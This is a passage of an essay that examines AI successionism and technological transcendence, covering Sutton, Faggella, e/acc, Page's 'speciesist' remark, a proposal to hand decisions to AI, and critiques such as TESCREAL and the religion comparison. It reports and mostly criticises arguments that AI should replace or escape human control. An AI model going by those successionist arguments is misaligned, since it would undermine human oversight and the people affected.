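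Sutton also thinks people should be proud of what is coming. He says that living things replicate without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand the minds they design, and those minds will design others. That doesn't describe present AI very well, since engineers train it and don't fully understand the result. In the abstract of his 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and wants people to embrace it with courage.

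Sutton dislikes the idea of controlling advanced AI. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which Sutton asks whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who did wrong. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, although he makes an exception for things like self-driving cars. The comparison with children overlooks the fact that a baby inherits roughly its parents' capacity for affection and guilt, while a machine has only what its training happens to give it. Patel adds that the Nazis were human too, so kinship offers little reassurance anyway.

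Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, wants humanity to build a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, he asks researchers and policy people what should come after humans and what would make it worthy. His own standard is "potentia", his term for the whole range of powers by which life persists and acts. By that standard, human love and happiness matter only as early examples of something larger. The term is vague enough that it's hard to say which machines wouldn't meet the standard.

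Faggella also holds symposiums on the subject, though some attendees disagree with him. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens with Brad Carson, a former congressman, telling one symposium that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. On the podcast, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed that the successor should be a wiser civilisation that uses AI.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". The movement's early notes say it has no particular allegiance to biology as the basis for intelligence. They urge people to follow the "thermodynamic will of the universe", on the theory that life spreads because it is good at using up free energy, and that more intelligent civilisations use more. Many of the investors and engineers who adopted the label seem to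 have meant only that they opposed regulating AI.

Nobody has counted the successionists. Landymore quotes one of their critics, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who thinks they are few but hold "stations of great influence".

### The "speciesist" quarrel

Larry Page, Google's co-founder, is one of the most influential people linked to the view, but the evidence comes from other people's accounts of a private argument with Elon Musk. The physicist Max Tegmark witnessed it at a birthday celebration for Musk in 2015 and described it in *Life 3.0* (2017). In his account, Page said digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of favouring his own species.

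Musk told the story under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* quotes him as saying he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He testified that Page replied that this would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives", and called him a "speciesist" for objecting. CNN asked Google for comment (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about how OpenAI had changed its structure.

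Page probably did make the accusation, since two witnesses remember it. The line about extinction is much less certain, because in these accounts only Musk reports it, and he did so eleven years later, in a case where it supported his explanation of why OpenAI existed. Tegmark remembers Page as more optimistic, believing that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds go free.

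### Would richer minds deserve the future?

Put together, these writers' views suggest an argument like this:

1. A mind matters because of what it can think and feel, whatever it is made of.
2. Machines could think and feel far more than people can.
3. So a future that belongs to machines could be much better than one that belongs to people.
4. Evolution favours the machines in any case.
5. So people should let them take over, and perhaps help.

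The first step is the best of the five. If a being can suffer, it would be odd to ignore its pain because it runs on silicon. Peter Singer popularized the term "speciesism" in arguing that people shouldn't discount an animal's suffering merely because of its species. But his principle is that equal interests deserve equal weight, so it can include machines without excluding humans. Objecting to the death of eight billion people isn't speciesist in his sense. The philosopher Bernard Williams went further in "The Human Prejudice" (2006) and defended loyalty to our own kind as such. He imagined benevolent, superior aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and thought that a human who sided with them would have misunderstood what ethics is for.

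The second step depends on whether the machines would be conscious. Moravec thought awareness would come by degrees. A robot that plans its movements keeps an internal model of its surroundings, and he saw such models as the beginnings of a consciousness like ours. Today's AI systems model a great deal about the world, yet people still disagree about whether these systems feel anything. According to functionalist theories, consciousness depends on what a system does, so a machine could have it. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness whatever program it ran. David Chalmers's argument from replacing neurons one at a time supports functionalism, but only for a machine that copies a brain's workings exactly, which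 AI companies aren't building.

If the machines felt nothing, they could fill the galaxy with marvels that nobody would enjoy. Nick Bostrom compared such a world to a Disneyland without children. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that he would also want a successor to value things like music. Any capable machine would study physics, because physics helps with almost any goal, but it might have no use for music. He would also find succession easier to accept if the machines were clearly separate individuals, since millions of copies of one model might be more like a hive.

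Even if the machines do have richer minds, it isn't obvious that they would count for more morally. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers what moral standing might depend on. If it depends on pleasure, a machine capable of vastly more pleasure could outweigh any number of people, which many philosophers take as a reason to doubt that standing depends on pleasure. If it depends on rationality, the answer turns on whether everyone above some threshold of rationality counts equally, a question that also arises for Max More's account of personhood.

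The third step also gives a reason to create machine minds but no reason to remove people. By Kurzweil's figures, the machines could easily do without the Earth, so even someone who cares only about total value should hardly mind if we stay.

The fourth step is hard to reconcile with the second. Competition favours whatever is good at acquiring resources and copying itself, and a machine could be excellent at both with no inner life at all. Bostrom worried in 2002 that competition would eliminate minds that spend resources on play. So evolution may well favour machines that aren't worth having.

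An outcome isn't worth pursuing just because evolution favours it, since evolution produced tapeworms as well as music. The thermodynamic version of the argument has the same problem, because a forest fire uses up free energy very effectively and nobody thinks that is a reason to start one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection favours AI over humans, and concluded that people should work hard to prevent that outcome. Moravec didn't think people had to accept whatever evolution produces. He wrote that we have acquired "partial sight" and can guide the process if we choose, which makes succession a choice that needs its own justification.

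### The people already here

The argument leaves out the right of people now alive not to be killed. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others, even though five lives are worth more than one. Likewise, machines with wonderful lives ahead of them would have no right to kill us to make room for themselves, and nobody would have the right to build them knowing that they would. This rules out violent succession, but not a slow one in which everyone lives comfortably and has fewer and fewer children.

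If succession is slow, the main question is consent. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. But his own argument starts from the claim that people can't agree on how to run the world, and if so, they can't agree to hand it over either. Someone who volunteers to have their own mind uploaded can't consent for neighbours who would have to live under a superintelligence. Sutton answers that most people already have little say, over nuclear weapons for instance, which is true, but people usually regard that as a problem to fix.

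Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to successors that don't inherit enough of what we care about, though he doesn't mind if they are strange or made of silicon. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), he argues that human values have many parts, and that leaving out one can ruin the rest. For example, a mind with every human value except a taste for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it forever without getting bored. It would judge each moment to be as good as possible, but the whole would seem pointless to us.

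A successionist can reply that human values have changed before and that our ancestors would have disliked many of ours. But those changes happened among people who shared a biology and argued about values with their parents. *Why I am not a successionist* favors our actual descendants spreading over the planets, even if more slowly and with less total happiness by some objective measure, over a supposedly better AI doing so. This is more a preference than an argument, though most parents feel similarly about their own children.

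In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit suggests that support for machines succeeding humanity spreads because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, so people welcome an ideology that turns the feared outcome into something heroic or inevitable. He may well be right, but that wouldn't make the ideology false, since many true beliefs are also comforting.

### Handing over power willingly

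A milder proposal would keep people alive but give the big decisions to machines. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI could be more virtuous and better informed than people, and fast enough to cope with a period of very rapid change. In the blogger's view, the AI should also be willing to revise its values in response to a good moral argument. Before any handover, people should have strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, and should have seen it do well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company.

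Much of the case depends on guesses about value. Bentham's Bulldog supposes that a world run on a fair compromise between moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world left to muddle through would have less than 10% of that, or under 1% of the best. On those figures, a handover with a 2% chance of the best world and a 98% chance of a worthless one would be better than keeping control and muddling through. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble, but anyone who finds it absurd has a reason to distrust the guesses.

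Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to representative democracy, in which people also let others decide for them. But voters can remove their representatives, and that is most of what makes the arrangement safe. The proposed method makes a handover even harder to reverse, because digital minds would receive political rights and come to make nearly all decisions through their numbers. If a million of them had the vote and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber humanity in a little over a year.

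The essay's best suggestion is a bargain in which people keep the nearby part of space and the machines get the rest. This would give both sides nearly everything they want, but someone would have to make sure the machines kept to the bargain.

### Is a posthuman future a kind of extinction?

Émile Torres thinks successionists and ordinary transhumanists differ less than they seem to. In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears, from final extinction, in which it disappears and leaves no successors. Suppose everyone uploads their mind or stays childless, and the last biological human dies in 2200 while billions of digital minds flourish. Torres counts this as human extinction, but it is not an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because intelligent life from Earth carries on.

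The distinction is useful because people who hear that an organisation wants to "protect humanity" probably assume that this means beings like themselves. But the distinction doesn't show that every terminal extinction would be wrong. *Homo sapiens* descends from species that are now extinct, and nobody thinks they were wronged merely by having descendants unlike themselves. It matters more whether anyone dies or loses a choice.

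One of Torres's objections to machines replacing humanity, in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), is that an uploaded mind wouldn't be you, so people who hoped to survive by uploading would be mistaken. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Torres adds that practically none of the 8.3 billion people on Earth want machines to take over, and that trying to make it happen might lead to violence. De Garis predicted much the same. Torres presents the violence as a forecast and endorses only debate and persuasion.

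The claim about 8.3 billion people goes beyond the evidence, as de Garis's audiences suggest. Torres also counts Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander as "pro-extinctionists", although both have spent years trying to stop AI from killing people. The label covers both someone who would let machines wipe us out and someone who hopes people will choose to upload their minds, although they disagree about nearly everything that matters to a person alive today.

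### Thiel's pause and Musk's bootloader

Two remarks by billionaires are often cited as evidence that Silicon Valley wants to replace humanity. The first comes from Peter Thiel's interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in June 2025. Douthat said that some people in AI hope for a successor species or a merger of mind and machine, then asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated and said that the question had many others hidden in it. When Douthat asked again, Thiel answered "Yes."

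Thiel may have paused because he was wondering whether people would still be the human race after the changes he wants. What he said next suggests this explanation, though many people took the pause as his real answer. He sounds like an old-fashioned transhumanist who wants people to transform their bodies and minds far more than medicine now allows. When uploading came up, he said, "I'd rather have my body". Torres, who has no sympathy for him, says Thiel doesn't seem to endorse replacing people with AI.

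Musk's remark is harder to interpret. In 2014, three years before Altman's post about merging used the same image, Musk wrote that he hoped people weren't just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. By early 2026 he had dropped the hope, and The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026) quotes him saying that humans are that bootloader. Pearl's *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 4 October that year he announced he would say "SI" instead of "AI", following President Trump's order. When an admirer pointed out that he had used the term back in 2014, Musk replied that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

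Torres collects reactions to Musk's post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and said that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that people are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presents the post more gently, as a new version of an old warning from someone who still worries about safety.

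The post doesn't say what should happen to people, and they could live alongside the machines that go to the stars. But a bootloader has no job once the main program is running, so the alarm is understandable. It also fits what Musk had said earlier in the year. In an interview described in Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*, he expected people to lose control within about ten years and put the chance that AI contributes to human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. He had decided to keep building AI because he thought nobody could stop it. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that Musk would be content as long as the machines were conscious and intelligent. If so, Musk has moved a long way towards a position he called insane in front of a jury in April.

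### Keeping superintelligence in human service

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft proposed an alternative in November 2025 called "humanist superintelligence". He wants systems that far exceed people at particular kinds of work, such as diagnosing disease or designing batteries, and that always serve people. They would have limited autonomy and no claim to rights. He also wants developers to avoid building machines that seem conscious, because people would campaign on their behalf.

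This would largely answer Sutton's charge of slavery, since nobody can enslave a thing that feels nothing. But there's no agreed test for consciousness, so a company could build a conscious machine without knowing it. A rival that gave its systems more freedom might also get more work out of them. Suleyman's plan therefore depends on other companies, or governments, accepting similar limits.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks governments for a stricter measure, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute released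 with the statement, 64% said superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns on this issue, but the margin is wide enough that different wording would probably not reverse the result.

Critics of the Statement ask how scientists could reach a consensus about a machine that nobody may build. Scientists could learn a good deal from weaker systems, though perhaps not enough. The word "controllably" is the obstacle for successionists, because Sutton's free citizens and Faggella's worthy successor are by definition beyond human control. They would fail the first condition even if they were perfectly benevolent and most people wanted them.

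## Is technological transcendence a religion or an ideology?

Kurzweil's vision of a universe that wakes up and the successionists' vision of machines worthy of succeeding us go far beyond anything a business needs. Critics have long asked why these visions attract people, and they offer four main explanations. The visions may be a religion without a god, they may be an ideology that grew out of eugenics, they may help sell technology, and they may help people avoid thinking about death and other limits.

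All four explain why people believe something, which leaves open whether it is true. Suppose you give a forecast a 20% chance on the technical evidence alone, and then learn that many well-informed people believe it. If they are three times as likely to believe it when it is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. If a critic then convinces you that these people would have believed it either way, because it comforts them or makes them rich, the factor of three drops to one and your estimate returns to 20%. To lower it further, the critic needs evidence about computers, brains or budgets.

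### The religion of technology

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineers inherited their greatest hopes from medieval Christianity. In the ninth century, the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena gave the practical crafts a role in salvation by treating them as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam lost. Francis Bacon later hoped that science would restore Adam's dominion over nature. Noble finds the same hope in spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI, and complains that people who want to transcend the human condition through technology neglect ordinary needs. His case is strong for Bacon, who wrote explicitly about the Fall, but weaker for modern AI researchers, most of whom would say they have no such hope.

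Transhumanism does have some direct links to religion. The nineteenth-century Russian librarian Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Orthodox Christian, wanted science to resurrect everyone who had ever died, and the cosmist movement grew from his ideas. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected human minds to converge on a final unity he called the Omega Point. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", wrote the introduction to the 1959 English edition of Teilhard's main book.

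Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison by reading ancient apocalypses, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, alongside the popular books of Hans Moravec and Kurzweil. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements in the ancient texts: alienation within the world, desire for a new, heavenly one, and purified bodies to live in there. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) adds that history ends in two stages in both the ancient and the modern accounts.

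| | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Evil powers make good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget and die |
| What will end it | God, soon and according to plan | Evolving technology, soon and inevitably |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | Virtual worlds, then a universe of thinking matter |
| New bodies | Glorified and angelic | Robotic or virtual |
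| The dead | God raises them | Computers recreate them |
| Two stages | Christ reigns on Earth before its final destruction | Machines make Earth a paradise before biological life gives way |

The match is close, but Geraci understates some differences. He attributes to both Moravec and Kurzweil the view that a replica of a person is as good as the original. That fits Moravec, but Kurzweil argued in 2005 that a copy of you would be someone else. The table also has no row for judgement. Ancient apocalypses promised persecuted people that God would punish the wicked, while Kurzweil expects no judgement, only better health and more intelligence for anyone who wants them.

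An idea's resemblance to religion doesn't show that it came from religion. Anyone who dislikes dying might imagine a deathless world with better bodies, even without the influence of the Book of Revelation. Geraci responds by pointing to Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Yet Japanese writers on robots rarely promised escape into a machine. This supports the idea that religious background shapes what people want from technology. But Japan is one country, and its government and industry also worked hard to make people accept robots. Geraci himself also says that science fiction by Arthur C. Clarke and others influenced Moravec, which gives Moravec's ideas a more immediate source than religion.

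Geraci's 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* also draws on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and users of the virtual world Second Life. Belief was uneven. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) reports that 30% of the robot hobbyists who answered an online survey had read at least one book of this kind. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people said they had never discussed his claims or Kurzweil's. Politicians paid more attention. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with doubling federal spending on the field. The effect of their advocacy is hard to verify, because many scientists and companies with no interest in immortality also wanted the money.

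Whether transhumanism is a religion depends on the definition. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily fits this definition, but so would a court case about the rights of chimpanzees. If a religion needs worship and a god who already exists, transhumanism mostly doesn't qualify. Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to several of the movements involved, thinks calling transhumanism a religion does little to discredit it, and points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933.

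The comparison with religion does support one argument against the forecasts themselves. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci observes that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He accepts that Kurzweil and Moravec, unlike prophets who rely on visions, have measurable trends on their side. But he doubts that exponential growth can last, and he sees a large gap between Kurzweil's work at Google, which involved suggesting replies to emails, and godlike machines. He wrote in 2018 that Moravec's future looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. That judgment now looks wrong about machine intelligence but fairly sound about uploading. Failed prophecies should count most against forecasts with no measurable trend behind them, so they are a much stronger reason to doubt the resurrection of the dead than to doubt human-level AI.

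### "Not yet"

Kurzweil openly uses religious language. Fisher and Severini recall that when he was asked in a documentary about his life whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." In a conversation with Bill Gates printed in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says that people need a new religion, because a main job of the old ones was to make sense of death when nobody could do anything about it. He adds that a universe saturated with intelligence would be about as close to God as he can imagine. Elsewhere in the book he describes evolution as moving towards the qualities that believers attribute to God, such as knowledge, beauty and love, but never reaching an infinite level of them.

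The writer George Gilder called Kurzweil's outlook a substitute for people who had lost their faith. Kurzweil grants that his outlook resembles religion but denies that he was looking for a replacement. He says he began studying trends for a practical reason, to judge which inventions would make sense by the time he finished them.

That is believable for the price curves, because Kurzweil's reading machine needed cheap computing and he had good reason to track its cost. It is less convincing for the sixth epoch, because the fate of matter in other galaxies doesn't affect when to launch a product. He may have drawn the curve for business reasons and later extended it for spiritual ones, so readers can judge the two parts separately.

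### Replies from the churches

Religious leaders have started to treat these hopes as competition. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments issued a note on AI called *Antiqua et nova* ("old and new"). It describes human intelligence as belonging to a whole person, with a body, relationships and an openness to truth and to God, and it calls AI a product of that intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. It also warns against looking to AI for the meaning that only God can give. The note says AI may be more seductive than the biblical idols, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI can at least seem to speak, and that people who worship AI are ultimately worshipping humanity.

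All of this is consistent with the possibility that machines might outperform people. The note's account of intelligence is about what a person is, so it conflicts with Kurzweil's 2029 forecast of what a machine can do only when he says that the machines will be human.

Francis's successor, Leo XIV (2026), gave the subject much more weight, making "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI the theme of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter that sets out Catholic teaching. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo issues 1st encyclical, urges safeguarding of human person* (2026), he contrasts two biblical building projects, the Tower of Babel and the rebuilt walls of Jerusalem, and asks people to abandon the first. OSV News' *'Magnifica Humanitas'* lists transhumanism among his subjects. It also reports his view that a "more moral AI" is not enough if only a few people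 decide what counts as moral, and his call for politics that can slow things down.

One part of the encyclical is titled "The authentic 'more than human': grace and Christian humanism". The title reflects common ground with transhumanists, since Christians also hope to pass beyond the human condition. Dante coined a verb for this, *trasumanar*, in the opening canto of *Paradiso*. But in Christian teaching it is a gift from God that nobody can build or buy, so a pope can share the longing and still think that engineers are mistaken to look for it in technology.

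RNS's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) reports that Leo insists a person's dignity comes simply from existing, not from abilities, wealth or conduct. This is the encyclical's most useful claim for the argument about humanity's successors, and it doesn't require faith. If it is right, having a richer mind would not entitle a machine to take anyone's place. The principle leaves open whether a machine could have dignity too, but the Southern Baptist Convention's ethics commission had already denied in 2019 that any technology could have human worth or moral agency.

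Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the launch in the Vatican that commercial and political pressures can conflict with doing the right thing. Religious and technological hopes mix more easily than the word "idol" suggests. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, regard technology as one of the ways God's promises may come true.

### From eugenics to AGI

Critics have accused Geraci of neglecting politics. In the 2019 symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali argued that Geraci's work on apocalyptic AI leaves out race and colonialism, which Geraci and Robinson called a powerful criticism in their introduction to the essay. Race is also central to the best-known attack on these ideas as an ideology, "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), by Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded,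 says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the paper set out to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

The acronym covers seven movements:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, its libertarian form from the 1990s
- singularitarianism, the expectation that a Singularity will come and can go well
- cosmism, in its modern version, which wants merged and uploaded minds to spread through space
- rationalism, the project of better reasoning that grew up around LessWrong
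- effective altruism, the attempt to do as much good as possible using evidence
- longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics

Gebru and Torres worked from the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their argument, which runs roughly like this:

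1. From Francis Galton onwards, eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others.
2. In the 1990s, new biotechnology made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres call this the second wave of eugenics.
3. Transhumanism, which eugenicists of the first wave developed, is the main form of the second wave, and the other six movements grew from it or around it.
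4. The seven share members, a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes with a fixation on IQ, and rich supporters.
5. Those supporters and their ideas drive the race to build AGI, which is a quest for a superior being.
6. A system meant to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can test it properly for safety.
7. The race already harms people, through polluting data centres and exploited workers, while talk of distant dangers helps companies avoid blame.

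They conclude that researchers should build systems with a clear purpose and limited scope.

Some ugly evidence supports step 4. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, by Torres, cites a racist email that Nick Bostrom sent to the extropian mailing list in the 1990s. Bostrom repudiated it in 2023, though Torres thinks the apology did not retract the email's claim about race and intelligence. The article also repeats a former effective altruist's account of a trial scheme that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120, and it quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk about less intelligent people having more children. That passage is less alarming in context, because Bostrom went on to say that IQ scores had been rising and that genetic technology would make the question moot long before evolution could have much effect. These examples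 justify suspicion of particular people and groups, but they don't show how common such attitudes are among the many thousands who belong to one of the seven movements.

Step 6 is the strongest part of the argument, and it does not depend on any link to eugenics. The abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, contrasts AGI with systems that engineers can evaluate for a specific application. A company can test a program that reads mammograms against known cases, but there is no such list of cases for a program that people will use for anything. The problem is serious, but it is a matter of degree, because evaluators can still look for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, and human doctors also do many things that no examination covered.

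### One creed, or one conversation?

Brennan accepts part of the thesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that slowing it down would cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligence descended from ours should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything a voter cares about but would seem very alike to a medieval peasant. The acronym TESCREAL helps outsiders notice these shared assumptions, and Andreessen has adopted it himself by putting "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

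Brennan rejects the inference that people who share a conversation also share a creed. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wishing to become posthuman. The Truthdig article defines a TESCREAList as anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements, which is broad enough to include people who spend their lives opposing each other. The academic paper is more careful. Globaia, which has published a guide to the paper, notes that not everyone involved holds all the views, and that the claim is about what drives the race to build advanced AI.

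Even in the careful version, knowing that someone accepts the bundle is very little help in predicting what they will do. If one man who holds the ideology funds AGI and another demands a worldwide ban on it, something else must explain the choice. Torres rejects the whole bundle but also wants a moratorium, and so agrees with Yudkowsky on the most important policy. They disagree largely about the reasons for it. Brennan thinks much of the wider quarrel is also factual, because whether people give priority to AI or worry more about the climate depends on whether they expect AI to threaten everyone within 30 years.

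A second objection is that Gebru and Torres judge ideas by their origins. Galton also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, partly to study heredity, and critics of AI companies still use them. A bad origin is a reason to check whether the fault survived, which step 4 tries to do, but the origin alone doesn't show that it has. The origin of the idea of AGI also doesn't affect whether AGI is possible.

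Torres's worry about longtermism is more philosophical. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain 10⁵⁸ digital people. If a project had one chance in 10⁴⁰ of securing that future, the expected gain would be 10¹⁸ lives, over a hundred million times the number of people now alive. By that calculation, almost any sacrifice today would seem justified, and Torres asks what would then be off limits.

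Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements treat such results as paradoxes to solve, and that people who work on AI risk mostly think the danger is large and near, so they don't need to rely on tiny probabilities. Effective altruists call it "getting off the crazy train" when they refuse to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. Brennan admits that nobody has a principled account of where to get off, which leaves everyone else dependent on the good sense of the people doing the calculations. Brennan is less persuasive when attacking Torres for wanting to end economic growth and technological innovation, because longtermism could be wrong even if those proposals are terrible.

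### How a forecast gains authority

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists, are more interested in how forecasts persuade people. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists", strong if they think this is inevitable and weak if they think it is only likely. In their view, the argument with sceptics depends on questions outside computer science, such as how far ahead anyone can predict technology and whether history has a direction. Politicians still treat it as a technical matter and defer to AI experts. In May 2023, hundreds of these experts signed a one-sentence warning about extinction, and within two weeks the UN Secretary-General cited it as a reason for global governance.

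Some think Kurzweil's confidence also reached people who reject his arguments. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on surveys of experts rather than the law of accelerating returns. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, where people were unusually likely to take the Singularity seriously, so enthusiasm could be counted as expert opinion. In this case, explaining why people hold a belief does reduce its value as evidence. This concern applies less to later polls. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047.

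Fisher and Severini also say that transformationalists have a lot to prove, because they must show that machines can be intelligent, that history will go on much as before and that technology will keep improving exponentially. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all three being true would be about a third. The civilisation Kurzweil predicts probably does depend on all three. An engineer who expects AGI in three years can assume much less, because recent progress could continue for three more years without a law of history. Sceptics make large assumptions too. Theodore Modis, who fits S-curves to a very wide range of trends, suggested in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since reached 92%.

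Their most interesting claim is that believing something is inevitable can help bring it about. Suppose a company loses 3 units if it races to build AGI, and 10 if it holds back while a rival races. If *q* is its estimate of the chance that the rival will race, its expected loss from holding back is 10*q*, so it should race whenever *q* is above 0.3. If a confident forecast raises both companies' estimates from 0.2 to 0.4, both will race, though neither would have done so without the forecast.

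This objection is strange because, if it is right, the forecast is more likely to come true. Belief can bring about something that is expensive but possible, though not something impossible like a perpetual-motion machine. The objection does count against calling the outcome inevitable, because a credible agreement might prevent a race that depends on expectations. People who want to stop AGI therefore have as much reason as any sceptic to challenge the idea that nothing can be done.

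### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines investment in AGI. Ordinary hype collapses when a product promised soon disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some uncertain date, so there is no fixed point at which it can fail. Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it, including what AGI means, what it would be for, when it will come and what it would be worth. These uncertainties let investors imagine whatever outcome they hope for. Warnings of extinction sustain the hype almost as well as promises of abundance, because both make the technology sound enormously powerful. In April 2025 OpenAI arranged to raise up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, which still had no generally accepted definition. It was then the largest private funding round a technology company had ever announced.

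The charge of vagueness does bear on a forecast's truth, because a claim with no definition or date can't be right or wrong. Sam Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is early 2030 and five thousand is the middle of 2038, and he allowed that it could take longer. Kurzweil does well by comparison because he named a year and bet money on it. Shane Legg has kept to roughly the same date since 2011, although Belsunces Gonçalves lists his forecast among those that show how unstable the timelines are.

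The paper overreaches when it says that AGI is sustained by speculation rather than scientific progress. OpenAI's finding that larger models perform better, which the paper cites, came from experiments. The paper also relies on quotations from technology leaders, which can show what they promised but not that the promises attracted investment. Investors may have been more impressed by the number of people paying for ChatGPT.

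A claim can be hyped and still be true. Investors in the late 1990s paid absurd prices for internet companies and many lost everything, but the internet still changed how most people live. Deep hype is a good reason to doubt a valuation or a convenient date. It casts the most doubt on distant promises, such as abundance for everyone or the colonisation of the galaxy, which attract attention now but which nobody can check for decades.

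### Escape from limits

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, combines several of these criticisms in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an ideology of technological salvation that appeals to its adherents for three reasons. It reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, it makes the endless growth of their companies look like a moral duty, and it promises transcendence of every limit, including death and ordinary moral restraints.

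Kurzweil clearly wishes to escape death. His father, a conductor, died of heart disease at 58, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept his father's papers for decades in the hope of recreating him, and has made a chatbot from them as a small first attempt. Treating this motive as a refutation of his ideas would be unkind, and also mistaken, because many people go into cancer research after losing a parent and nobody thinks less of their results.

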